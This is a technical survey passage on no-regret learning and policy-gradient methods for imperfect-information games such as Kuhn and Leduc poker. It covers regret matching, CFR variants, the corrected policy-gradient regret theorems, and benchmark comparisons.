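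Zinkevich and colleagues proved a simpler but looser bound for another local learner. It is proportional to the number of decision points and comes to 0.34 per hand for Kuhn poker. They also note that in poker the bound need not grow with the number of card groups. This can be seen from the c_j, since dividing the cards more finely spreads the same total probability over more decision points.

The tuned step at j is inversely proportional to c_j. In Kuhn poker every c_j is the same, but in larger games they can differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a benchmark reaches 100 decision points with the same number of actions, one with c_j = 1 and the others with c_j = 0.01. With a separately tuned step at each point, the bound is proportional to the sum of the c_j, which is 1.99. With the best single step size for all of them, the sum is replaced by √(100 × 1.0099), or about 10, so the bound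 is about five times as large.

If all decision points share a step size that is too small for the rarely reached ones, the learners at those points hardly change their strategies. With a step of 0.005, the queen's calling probability in the example would rise by only 0.0002 per round and take 2,400 rounds to reach 1, although calling is clearly better. In a large game, the strategies at some points would still be close to uniform when the run ends.

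Each copy also needs its whole payoff vector in every round, including rounds in which play never reached its decision point. A program that plays against itself can compute this, but a player at a table usually can't. Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games*, treat a player who does not know the game tree in advance and sees only the observations and payoff of each hand as played. Their method has regret of order T^(3/4) with high probability, against any opponent. They explain that exploring a little at each decision point is not enough, because the bound for the obvious estimator is inversely proportional to the smallest probability of reaching any outcome. If a player explores with probability 0.1 at each of six successive decisions, that smallest probability can be as low as one in a million.

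### Averaging over the tree

In a two-player zero-sum game, the equality between the duality gap and the two players' regrets per round still holds if the players average their strategies in the sequence form. At a single decision point this means weighting each round by the player's own reach probability:

average probability of a at j = the sum over t of π_t(j) x_t,j(a), divided by the sum over t of π_t(j),

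where π_t(j) is the player's own part in round t. Suppose the player in round 1 always checks the queen and always calls, and in round 2 checks with probability 0.1 and always folds. The correct average calls with probability 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A plain mean of the two local strategies gives 0.5, which corresponds to a way of playing that the learner never came close to.

The payoff vectors omit the player's own probability of reaching a decision point, but the average strategy is weighted by it. If a program computes this average incorrectly, its local regrets can still fall as expected while the duality gap stops improving.

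Farina, Kroer and Sandholm point out that the equality can fail under alternating updates, because it assumes both players face each other's strategies from the same round. In their counterexample, one player picks x between 0 and 1 and pays xy to the other, who picks y between 0 and 1. The strategies alternate between 0 and 1 so that both players have zero regret under alternating updates. Yet both averages are 0.5, and the first player would gain by switching to 0. They call the problem more theoretical than practical, and later work proved that regret matching plus, described next, is safe to combine with alternation.

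### Regret matching

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) puts a no-regret learner at each decision point and gives it counterfactual values. Any no-regret learner will work, but most programs use regret matching or a variant of it instead of GIGA.

Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, keeps a running total for each action of the amount by which it has beaten the player:

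new total for a = old total for a + r_t(a) − r_t · x_t.

The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it can play any strategy and usually plays the uniform one. Regret matching plus, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, differs only in resetting any negative total to zero after every round, and neither method needs a projection.

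Neither method needs a step size, because multiplying all payoffs by a constant scales all the totals equally and leaves their proportions unchanged. A copy at a point that the opponents reach once in a million hands therefore learns just as readily as one at the start of the game. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) call this a central practical advantage in sequential games, where the scale of the payoffs varies from point to point.

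In the Kuhn example, the player's mixture was worth −5/24, so after one round calling has a total regret of 1/24 and folding −1/24. Both versions of regret matching now call with certainty, while GIGA with a step of 1 calls with probability 0.542. Suppose the opponent bluffs half the time for the first 100 rounds and then never bluffs again. Calling is then worth −1/3 and folding −1/6. The table shows how quickly each learner stops calling.

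| Rounds since the last bluff | GIGA, step 1 | Regret matching | Regret matching plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.917 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret matching is slow to return to folding here because folding's total regret fell to −199/24 over the first 100 rounds and rises by only 4/24 per round. Regret matching plus resets negative totals to zero, so it needed only one bad round for calling before it started folding. *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2024) gives the purpose of this reset as reusing a promising action promptly.

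The difference between regret matching and regret matching plus corresponds exactly to the one between lazy and greedy projection. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, proved that, in a transformed space, regret matching is follow-the-regularised-leader and regret matching plus is online gradient descent. Their proof uses Blackwell's theory of approachability, which concerns how a player can steer the average of a sequence of vectors into a target set. Here each vector lists the regrets of the actions, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive entry.

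### Regret matching plus as gradient descent

The tools of the third section are enough to handle regret matching plus. Let q_t be the vector of totals, starting at zero, and let g_t be the vector with entries r_t(a) − r_t · x_t. The update adds g_t to q_t and sets negative entries to zero. Setting a vector's negative entries to zero gives the closest non-negative vector, so the update is a gradient step followed by a projection onto the set of non-negative vectors instead of the simplex. The strategy is q_t divided by the sum of its entries.

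The player's own strategy never beats itself, so g_t · x_t = 0. Since q_t is a multiple of x_t, g_t · q_t is zero too. Now take the one-round inequality from GIGA's regret proof, which holds for any closed convex set, with a step size η and a benchmark e that has a 1 for action a and zeros elsewhere:

g_t(a) ≤ (|q_t − e|² − |q_{t+1} − e|²) / (2η) + η |g_t|² / 2.

The left side is the amount by which a beat the player in round t. Adding up the rounds from q_1 = 0 gives

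R_T ≤ 1/(2η) + (η/2)(|g_1|² + … + |g_T|²).

A different η would multiply every total by the same factor and leave the strategies as they were. The inequality therefore holds for the same play with every value of η at once, including the best one, and

R_T ≤ √(|g_1|² + … + |g_T|²).

For n actions and payoffs between −r_max and r_max, |g_t|² is at most 4(n − 1) r_max², so the regret of regret matching plus is at most 2 r_max √((n − 1)T). This is twice the bound for GIGA with a uniform start and the tuned step, but regret matching plus achieves it without needing T or r_max as inputs.

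The update can also be written as a step on the simplex. Let β_t be the sum of the entries of q_t. Then q_t = β_t x_t, and dividing the update by β_{t+1} shows that

x_{t+1} = the projection onto the simplex of (β_t x_t + r_t) / β_{t+1}.

When the sum does not change, this is a GIGA step of size 1/β. When the sum grows, the old strategy also gets less weight. In the Kuhn example, the first round without a bluff raised the sum from 1/24 to 5/24, so the step size was 24/5 = 4.8, compared with 1 for GIGA. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) likewise treat the length of the vector of totals as the inverse of a learning rate in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*. Regret matching plus thus sets the step size at each decision point from the regrets observed there.

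### Performance on benchmark games

Zinkevich and colleagues used regret matching on a simplified Texas hold'em with 1.65 × 10¹² game states, a hundred times as many as earlier methods had handled. They sampled the cards in each round, so a round visited only 18,496 states, and 2 billion rounds took less than 14 days on four processors. The best opponent within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting strategy, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. An opponent might win more in the full game, where computing the best opponent's winnings was intractable.

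CFR+ combines regret matching plus with alternating updates and an average that weights round t by t. Its guaranteed convergence rate is still 1/√T, but it converges much faster than CFR in practice. Bowling and co-workers used it in 2015 to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em almost exactly. *Regret Matching+* (2023) notes that theory had explained very little of this success.

Gradient descent has done well in sequential games when its step sizes were chosen carefully or the problem suited it. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm ran online gradient descent with projection at each decision point to compute quantal response equilibria, in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best. It converged far faster than CFR+ in a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. In the small poker game Leduc, it was about as fast at first and faster later. The comparison favours gradient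 descent because CFR+ was computing a Nash equilibrium, while the penalty that defines a quantal response equilibrium makes the losses strongly convex.

Liu and colleagues (2021) compared methods for finding a Nash equilibrium in eight benchmark games. Their best gradient method uses Euclidean distance and sets the step size at each decision point according to how often the opponent reaches it on average. After a coarse search for the one remaining constant, it beat ordinary gradient methods of the same family in every game and was slower than CFR+ only in the two games with the most randomness. The method isn't simply GIGA at each decision point, because it passes slightly different values up the tree than CFR does. The result is still consistent with the bound above, which requires step sizes that depend on the reach probabilities.

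Very smooth learners have done less well. Farina, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, put optimistic learners at the decision points and forced those deeper in the tree to change more slowly. They proved a rate of T^(−3/4), the first for a version of CFR that beats 1/√T. On poker endgames the method was faster than the original CFR but slower than the newer Discounted CFR, which gives less weight to early regrets and has a worse guarantee.

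Adding a prediction to regret matching plus helped much more. The predictive version counts the latest regret vector a second time when it chooses the next strategy, as optimistic gradient steps do with payoffs. In the 2020 paper, Farina and colleagues tested it on 18 games. After 500 rounds, its duality gap on Battleship and a pursuit game was three to six orders of magnitude smaller than those of the other methods. It was the fastest method on nearly all the non-poker games, but Discounted CFR was faster on most poker games, where the predictions were less accurate.

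The link to gradient descent exposes a weakness in prediction. The vector of totals can shrink, which lengthens the steps and makes the player's strategy jump about, so its opponent finds it harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that the predictive method converges at only about 1/√T on one game with three actions per player. Their variant keeps the vector from shrinking. It needs no step size, reaches the optimal rate of 1/T for average strategies, and matches or beats the predictive method on benchmark games.

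Nguyen and colleagues found in November 2026 that adding only half of the latest regret vector, a simpler change, also works. For two-player zero-sum games in which each player moves once, they proved that alternating updates give a rate of 1/T for the average strategies and make the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium. Half is the only fixed fraction that satisfies a condition their proof needs. In most comparisons on 15 sequential games, adding half of the vector took fewer rounds and less time than adding all of it, but the convergence proof does not extend to those games.

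These results depend heavily on whether the players update alternately or simultaneously. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, on one game with four actions per player, the half-prediction method converges with alternating updates, but with simultaneous updates it keeps returning strategies with a duality gap of at least about 0.58 in the long run. In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, Li and Huang (2026) put the usual speed-up from alternation at a factor of 10 to 100 and call it largely unexplained. They tested the common explanation that alternation is a form of optimism, because the second player sees the first player's new strategy before it moves. They gave a predictive learner the same information, which it used once and then discarded, while the alternating learner added it to its totals. On a family of games with two actions per player, the predictive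 learner's duality gap ended up 5 to 154 times larger than the alternating learner's. Three other explanations also failed on 47 matrix games and on small versions of poker and liar's dice.

Zhang and colleagues also tested optimistic gradient descent with a step size that shrinks more when its past predictions have been less accurate. It mostly performed as well as their best version of regret matching across their benchmark games, and they describe it as the first gradient-descent method to come close to the state of the art in sequential games. Both methods adjust their steps to the payoffs observed, which suggests that much of regret matching's lead over fixed-step gradient descent comes from its automatic step size.

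## When policy gradients inherit the guarantee and when they do not

In the last section, every copy of GIGA received its payoff vector from a program that walked through the game tree in every round. A policy-gradient method learns instead from the hands it plays. It treats the player's expected payoff as a function of all the player's action probabilities, estimates the slope of that function from the results of those hands, and moves the probabilities in the direction that should increase the payoff. Such methods need no model of the game and work well with neural networks, so they are common in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards.

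*Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) connects policy-gradient methods to GIGA. If the player keeps its probabilities in a table, a policy-gradient step followed by a projection is exactly one GIGA step at every decision point s. The paper calls the local learner at s GIGA(s). But GIGA(s) receives a different payoff vector from the one that the decomposition of regret requires, so the player can lose its regret guarantee.

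### Three signals for one decision

The player's expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs at every possible ending of a hand, each weighted by its probability. The probability of action a at decision point j is a factor in the probabilities of exactly those endings that pass through a at j. Differentiating with respect to it removes this factor and leaves the player's earlier and later action probabilities, everyone else's probabilities and the payoffs. The derivative is therefore the counterfactual value of a multiplied by the player's own reach probability at j.

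Reinforcement learning also uses the action value, or Q-value, which is the average payoff of an action once play has reached the decision point. Calculating this average involves dividing by the probability of reaching that point. With perfect recall, the player's own part of that probability is the same for every state in the decision point, so it cancels, and the action value equals the counterfactual value divided by everyone else's reach probability.

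The next table gives all three signals when a player holding the queen in Kuhn poker checks and then faces a bet. As before, the opponent always bets the king and bets the jack half the time, so everyone else's part is 1/4. The player checks the queen half the time. The last column shows the calling probability after one GIGA step of size 1 from (1/2, 1/2).

| Signal | Multiple of the counterfactual value | Call | Fold | Gap | New calling probability |
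|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual value | 1 | −1/6 | −1/4 | 1/12 | 0.542 |
| Policy gradient | 1/2 | −1/12 | −1/8 | 1/24 | 0.521 |
| Action value | 4 | −2/3 | −1 | 1/3 | 0.667 |

In any one round, the three signals rank the actions in the same order. If the multiples never changed, they would only change the step size, and GIGA's regret bound would still hold with a different constant.

The policy gradient is attractive because it is the easiest signal to estimate. A decision point appears in sampled hands as often as all the players' choices and chance together lead to it, so the results of those hands are already weighted correctly. To estimate a counterfactual value from the same hands, the player must divide by its own reach probability. If it checks the queen once in 100 deals, it must multiply each result by 100, which makes the estimates very noisy. Walking through more of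 the tree avoids the division but can be impractically slow. For the board game Stratego, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, estimate that a standard method of this kind would visit more than 10²⁰⁰ decision points per round, while a single played game visits at most 4,000.

### Low regret on the wrong signal

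Suppose a learner chooses between actions A and B. In half of the rounds A's payoff is 1, B's is 0 and the weight on the signal is 1. In the other half A's payoff is 0, B's is 3 and the weight is 0.1. After weighting, A's advantage in the first kind of round is 1 and B's advantage in the second is only 0.3, so the learner settles on A and has no regret on the signal it receives. Over T rounds, A's unweighted payoffs total T/2 and B's total 3T/2, so the learner's unweighted regret is T.

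An opponent can easily create such weights for a player who learns from action values, because the opponent controls its own reach probability. Suppose that in odd rounds of Kuhn poker the opponent bets the jack one time in ten and never bets the king, and in even rounds it always bets the king and never the jack. For a learner holding the queen and facing a bet, the action value of calling is 3 higher than that of folding in odd rounds and 1 lower in even rounds, so a GIGA learner with small steps ends up calling. In counterfactual value, calling gains only 1/20 over folding in odd rounds and loses 1/6 in even rounds. Folding is better by 7/60 over each pair of rounds, so the learner's regret at this decision point grows by about 0.058 per hand.

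The policy gradient weights each decision by the player's own probability of reaching it, so it can fail even without a hostile opponent. In the simplest example, a player can stay out for a payoff of 0, or enter and then choose A for a payoff of −1 or B for a payoff of 3. If the player always stays out and would choose A after entering, the gradient favours staying out because entering would lead to A. The gradient for the choice between A and B is zero because the player never reaches it. The player therefore stays out forever, and its regret grows by 3 per round.

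Forcing the player to enter at least one time in ten fixes this case, but an opponent can still exploit the changing weights. In the next table, the payoffs change in four phases. The player uses true policy gradients with a step size of 0.01 and starts by always entering and always choosing A. The last column gives the regret against the fixed plan "enter, then B".

| Rounds | Staying out pays | After entering, A and B pay | What happens to the player | Regret |
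|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1 | 0 and 0 | Entering falls from 1 to 0.1 | −80.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 and 3 | A falls only from 1 to 0.85 | 252.8 |
| 180 | 0 | 1 and 1 | Entering rises from 0.1 to 1 | 81.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 and 0 | A returns from 0.85 to 1 | −97.7 |

The player ends where it began, so the opponent can repeat the cycle. Each repetition adds 156 to the regret, or 0.28 per round. As in the earlier tour of rock-paper-scissors, a smaller step does not help. If the same player learned from counterfactual values, the decomposition would limit its regret to about 14 per cycle, plus a one-off term of at most 200. The 14 per cycle would not grow with smaller steps.

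### The corrected theorems

The original version of the paper by Srinivasan and colleagues stated regret bounds that grew like the square root of the number of rounds. In 2020 they corrected both theorems. The first concerns a player who follows the true policy gradient, uses Zinkevich's step size of 1/√k in round k, and keeps every probability positive. After K rounds its regret is at most

(N / π_min) [√K + (√K − 1/2) n Δ²] + O(K),

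where N is the number of the player's decision points, π_min is the smallest value of its own reach probability, n is the number of actions and Δ is the range of the payoffs. The expression in square brackets is Zinkevich's bound for one copy of GIGA. The second theorem covers a player who learns from action values, and it has the same form without the factor 1/π_min.

The correction added an O(K) term, an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Regret in a game with bounded payoffs never grows faster than that, so the corrected theorems guarantee nothing in the long run. Srinivasan and colleagues accordingly say that their variants may not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

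Their appendix shows where the original proof went wrong. GIGA(s) has low regret on the weighted signal, and the proof divided this regret by the smallest weight to bound the unweighted regret. That step would be valid if every round's regret were positive, but rounds with negative regret may carry large weights and outweigh the positive ones. In the example with A and B, the weighted regret for not playing B is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 over each pair of rounds. Dividing it by 0.1 still gives a negative number, while the unweighted regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The same problem arises when the signal is the action value, although the weights are then at least 1.

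Srinivasan and colleagues tried two repairs. One relied on a stronger property, that regret never falls far below zero, and the other on the shrinking steps, which limit how fast the weights can change in self-play. Neither worked. They kept finding a counterexample in which the regret swings between positive and negative values in a triangular wave of decreasing height, and the positive parts still add up to more than order √K. They do not know how often such sequences occur in practice. (Greedy projection lacks the stronger property anyway, since its regret was −193.5 in the earlier example with 100 rounds of heads and then 100 of tails.)

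### Tests on Kuhn and Leduc poker

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested policy gradients with neural networks, where the theorems would not apply even without the error. One network, the actor, outputs the action probabilities, and a second, the critic, learns the action values from sampled hands. Each has two hidden layers of 128 units.

They compared three update rules. Q-based policy gradient (QPG) follows the ordinary slope, using the critic's values for all actions. Regret policy gradient (RPG) reduces the sum of the positive advantages, where an action's advantage is its value minus the strategy's average value. Regret matching policy gradient (RMPG) follows the slope but ignores actions with negative advantages. RPG's update equals QPG's update multiplied by the number of actions with a positive advantage, so the two are identical with only two actions.

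The networks produce probabilities through a softmax function, which exponentiates a score for each action and normalises the results. This removes the need for a projection but also changes the learning dynamics. With two actions, GIGA changes the probability x of the first at a rate of half the payoff gap, whatever the value of x. Under QPG with one score per action, the rate is 2x²(1 − x)² times the gap, which is about 640 times smaller at x = 0.01 than at x = 0.5.

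The test games were Kuhn poker and Leduc poker. The two-player version of Leduc has six cards in two suits and two rounds of betting, with a public card revealed between the rounds. The main baseline was neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), in which one network learns a best response to the opponents' average play and another learns to imitate the player's own average. A second baseline, A2C, is a standard actor-critic method whose critic estimates only the value of each state. Srinivasan and colleagues computed the duality gap of the average strategy for NFSP and of the current strategy for the policy-gradient methods.

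In two-player Leduc, NFSP improved faster at first, but the new methods caught up in the long run. All of them improved much faster than A2C, though RMPG seemed to level off. Against fixed opponents that used the average strategy from 500 rounds of CFR, QPG and RPG earned more than A2C and eventually more than NFSP.

These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers tuned their own methods over a grid of settings but took NFSP's settings from an earlier paper. They also planned to compare against a sampled version of CFR with neural networks, but could not get stable results from it. In matching pennies, their update rules make the strategies cycle and only the averages converge, so something else must explain why the current strategies in poker were good. One possible explanation is the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the strategy mixed, which worked best at 0.1 in every game.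 Later work gives such bonuses a central role.

### Local no-regret learning with Q-values

CFR assumes perfect recall and games that always end. Many reinforcement learning problems satisfy neither condition, because the same state can recur indefinitely. For such problems, Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, propose local no-regret learning (LONR), which puts a no-regret learner at each state. For each action, the learner receives the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the current strategy there. This action value is not weighted by reach probabilities.

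They prove that the averages of these values converge to the correct ones in a Markov decision process, which has a single player and fixed probabilities of moving between states. Because the probabilities are fixed, the average value passed back from a next state is the average of what the learner in that state earned, and low regret keeps that average from falling far below the value of the best action. The proof also needs the stronger property mentioned above, because a learner that earned much more than its best fixed action would pass back values that are too high. Hedge and the lazy form of gradient descent have this property. The theory also covers rewards that change over time, but not changing transition probabilities.

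Their appendix gives an example of what goes wrong when transitions change. At some state, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second 0 in odd rounds, and the rewards are reversed in even rounds. A learner that mixes equally has no regret and averages 0.5. If the player arrives from a particular earlier state only in odd rounds, the first action is worth 1 on those visits, but LONR passes back 0.5 to the earlier state. In a game, the other players' strategies change the transitions in this way, so Srinivasan and colleagues met the same difficulty.

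Kash and colleagues then tested LONR on a small two-player game where methods based on action values fail. In the game's only equilibrium in fixed strategies, player 1 chooses "send" with probability 2/3, but the action values don't determine that probability. With Hedge, regret matching, regret matching plus or Discounted CFR as the local learner, the average strategies converged to the wrong probabilities. With optimistic Hedge or RM++, a new variant of regret matching, both the average and current strategies reached 2/3. Optimistic Hedge failed when it counted the latest payoffs twice, as is usual, but worked when it counted them four or more times. They did not test GIGA.

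RM++ adds up only the positive part of each round's regret. A simple payoff sequence contradicts the proof by Kash and colleagues that it is no-regret. Suppose actions A and B have payoffs of 1 and 0 in odd rounds, and 0 and 0.5 in even rounds. RM++ settles at playing A with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and its regret against always playing A grows by about 0.10 per round. Its good behaviour in self-play is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against other opponents.

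### Weights that change slowly

A small change to GIGA's regret proof shows what would make a reweighted signal safe. Let m_t be the number that turns the signal back into the counterfactual value. It is 1 divided by the player's own reach probability for the policy gradient, and everyone else's reach probability for the action value. Multiplying the one-round inequality by m_t gives a bound on the regret that matters, but the distance terms no longer cancel when summed. They leave

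(m_t − m_{t−1}) |x_t − z|² / (2η)

for each round. The squared distance is at most 2, so the extra regret is at most the total of all the increases in m_t, divided by η. If the weights never change, the extra regret is zero. If they change by an amount proportional to η in every round, as in the four-phase cycle, it can be a constant amount per round.

Liu and colleagues (2024) control this term in two ways. They use larger step sizes at decision points deeper in the tree, so earlier choices, which determine the reach probabilities, change slowly compared with the learner that depends on them. They also penalise each player for straying from a mixed strategy. The penalty adds curvature, which contributes a negative multiple of |x_t − z|² to each round, as strong convexity did in the proof of logarithmic regret. This negative term outweighs the extra one if the steps higher up the tree are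 small enough relative to the local step and the strength of the penalty. Every action must also keep a minimum probability, so that no m_t becomes too large.

QFR learns from sampled hands without dividing by the player's own reach probability. When both players use it in a two-player zero-sum game, at least one of the strategies it produces over T rounds comes within order 1/√T of the equilibrium of the penalised game, ignoring logarithmic factors. Distance here is measured by a Bregman divergence, which generalises squared distance. The player finds this strategy by checking the duality gap from time to time. The penalised equilibrium is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error proportional to the strength of the penalty.

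In tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice and a small hidden-information version of Hex, QFR beat sampled versions of CFR and CFR+ in every game. Its only loss was to another rival in liar's dice, by 0.174 to 0.167. These experiments used the same step size at all decision points, which violates the theorem's conditions, so those conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

Kalogiannis and Farina (2025) went further in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proving that the current strategies converge in a number of rounds and sampled hands that is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Their players update in turn, one with larger steps than the other, and both are subject to a penalty like QFR's. One of the three versions they cover is projected gradient ascent on the probabilities themselves,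 which is closely related to GIGA(s).

The proof uses the sequence form, in which a player's expected payoff is linear. The payoff is not concave in the local probabilities, so gradient ascent might get stuck at a point where the slope offers no improvement but a better reply exists. Kalogiannis and Farina show that this cannot happen if the player reaches every decision point with some minimum probability. In the example above, the player who stayed out forever got stuck because its reach probability was zero.

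Under their exploration rule, the player flips a biased coin at the start of each game, with probability γ of heads. On heads, the player picks one of its decision points at random and plays the actions that lead there, then returns to its normal strategy. Its own contribution to the probability of reaching any of its decision points is therefore at least γ divided by the number of those points. With γ = 0.1 and six successive decisions, this bound is 1 in 60, compared with 1 in a million for a player who explores separately at each decision.

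The proof is designed not to rely on regret. It shows that two players who both follow the method approach an equilibrium, but it does not cover a player facing an arbitrary opponent, such as the one in the four-phase cycle. By contrast, copies fed with counterfactual values can have both regret and convergence guarantees. Zhang and colleagues proved that CFR with adaptive gradient steps at each decision point has bounded total regret in self-play, and that its best strategy so far approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, if the game has an equilibrium that reaches every decision point.

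### Pulling strategies towards a reference

The penalties in these methods compensate for changing weights and also stop the cycling described earlier. Suppose two GIGA players in matching pennies use a step size of 0.1 and each incurs a penalty of (λ/2)|x − c|², where c is the uniform strategy and λ is 0.5. Each round then multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.9425 instead of 1.04, so the strategies spiral inwards.

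In other games, the penalty also changes where the strategies settle. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies in which player 1 earns 1 if both play heads, 2 if both play tails and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium, each plays heads with probability 2/3. With the same penalty and λ = 0.5, the players instead settle at probabilities of heads of 0.6 and 0.7, where the duality gap is 0.1. If they start again with those strategies as the new reference, they settle at 0.67 and 0.69, with a gap of 0.03. Each further repetition cuts the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of √10.

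Practical methods usually measure the distance from the reference strategy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities by their ratios. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) moves the reference periodically, as in the example, and converges to a Nash equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) keeps the reference fixed and adds a second penalty for moving far in one step. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that MMD is only guaranteed to reach a quantal response equilibrium, so some error remains however long it runs. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and L. (2025) combine a moving reference with standard policy-gradient updates and prove that their idealised procedure gets strictly closer to equilibrium each time the reference moves. On small benchmark games, the practical version matched or beat earlier model-free methods, and it also ran on Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em.

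A fixed reference is also useful when a program keeps learning during play. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if the reference strategies have a duality gap of ε, the new penalised equilibrium has a gap of at most ε + M√(4ε/λ), where M is the largest payoff and λ is the strength of the penalty. This bound can be loose; it is about 0.2 when ε = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and M = 1. Even so, in their Battleship tests, a player with extra learning during play won more than 80% of games against an opponent without it.

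### Tests on larger games

Methods that can visit every decision point many times have an advantage in small poker games, so results from those games provide little evidence about learning in games where most situations are new. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote programs that compute exact exploitability, defined as half the duality gap, for five games with between 6 and 27 million decision points. One is a version of liar's dice, and the others are forms of noughts and crosses and of Hex in which players do not see each other's moves.

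They compared seven methods. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods: MMD, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and phasic policy gradient (PPG). PPO is among the most widely used methods in reinforcement learning, but researchers had mostly treated it as a weak baseline for games of this kind. The other four were NFSP, R-NaD, the CFR-based ESCHER, and PSRO, which repeatedly computes best responses to mixtures of earlier strategies. They ran each method with 50 settings on each game, using three random seeds, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, for 7,000 runs in all.

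The three general-purpose methods did best and were roughly level. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes matched them but usually did worse, PSRO succeeded only occasionally, and ESCHER was never competitive. The three best methods all limit the size of each update and reward mixed strategies, and the settings gave that reward more weight than is usual in single-player problems, so the result does not show that the plain policy gradient of the 2018 theorems works well.

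Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They tested only one method from each rival family, although dozens of variants exist, and four of their five games resemble one another. They also stopped every run after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested that all the methods were still improving.
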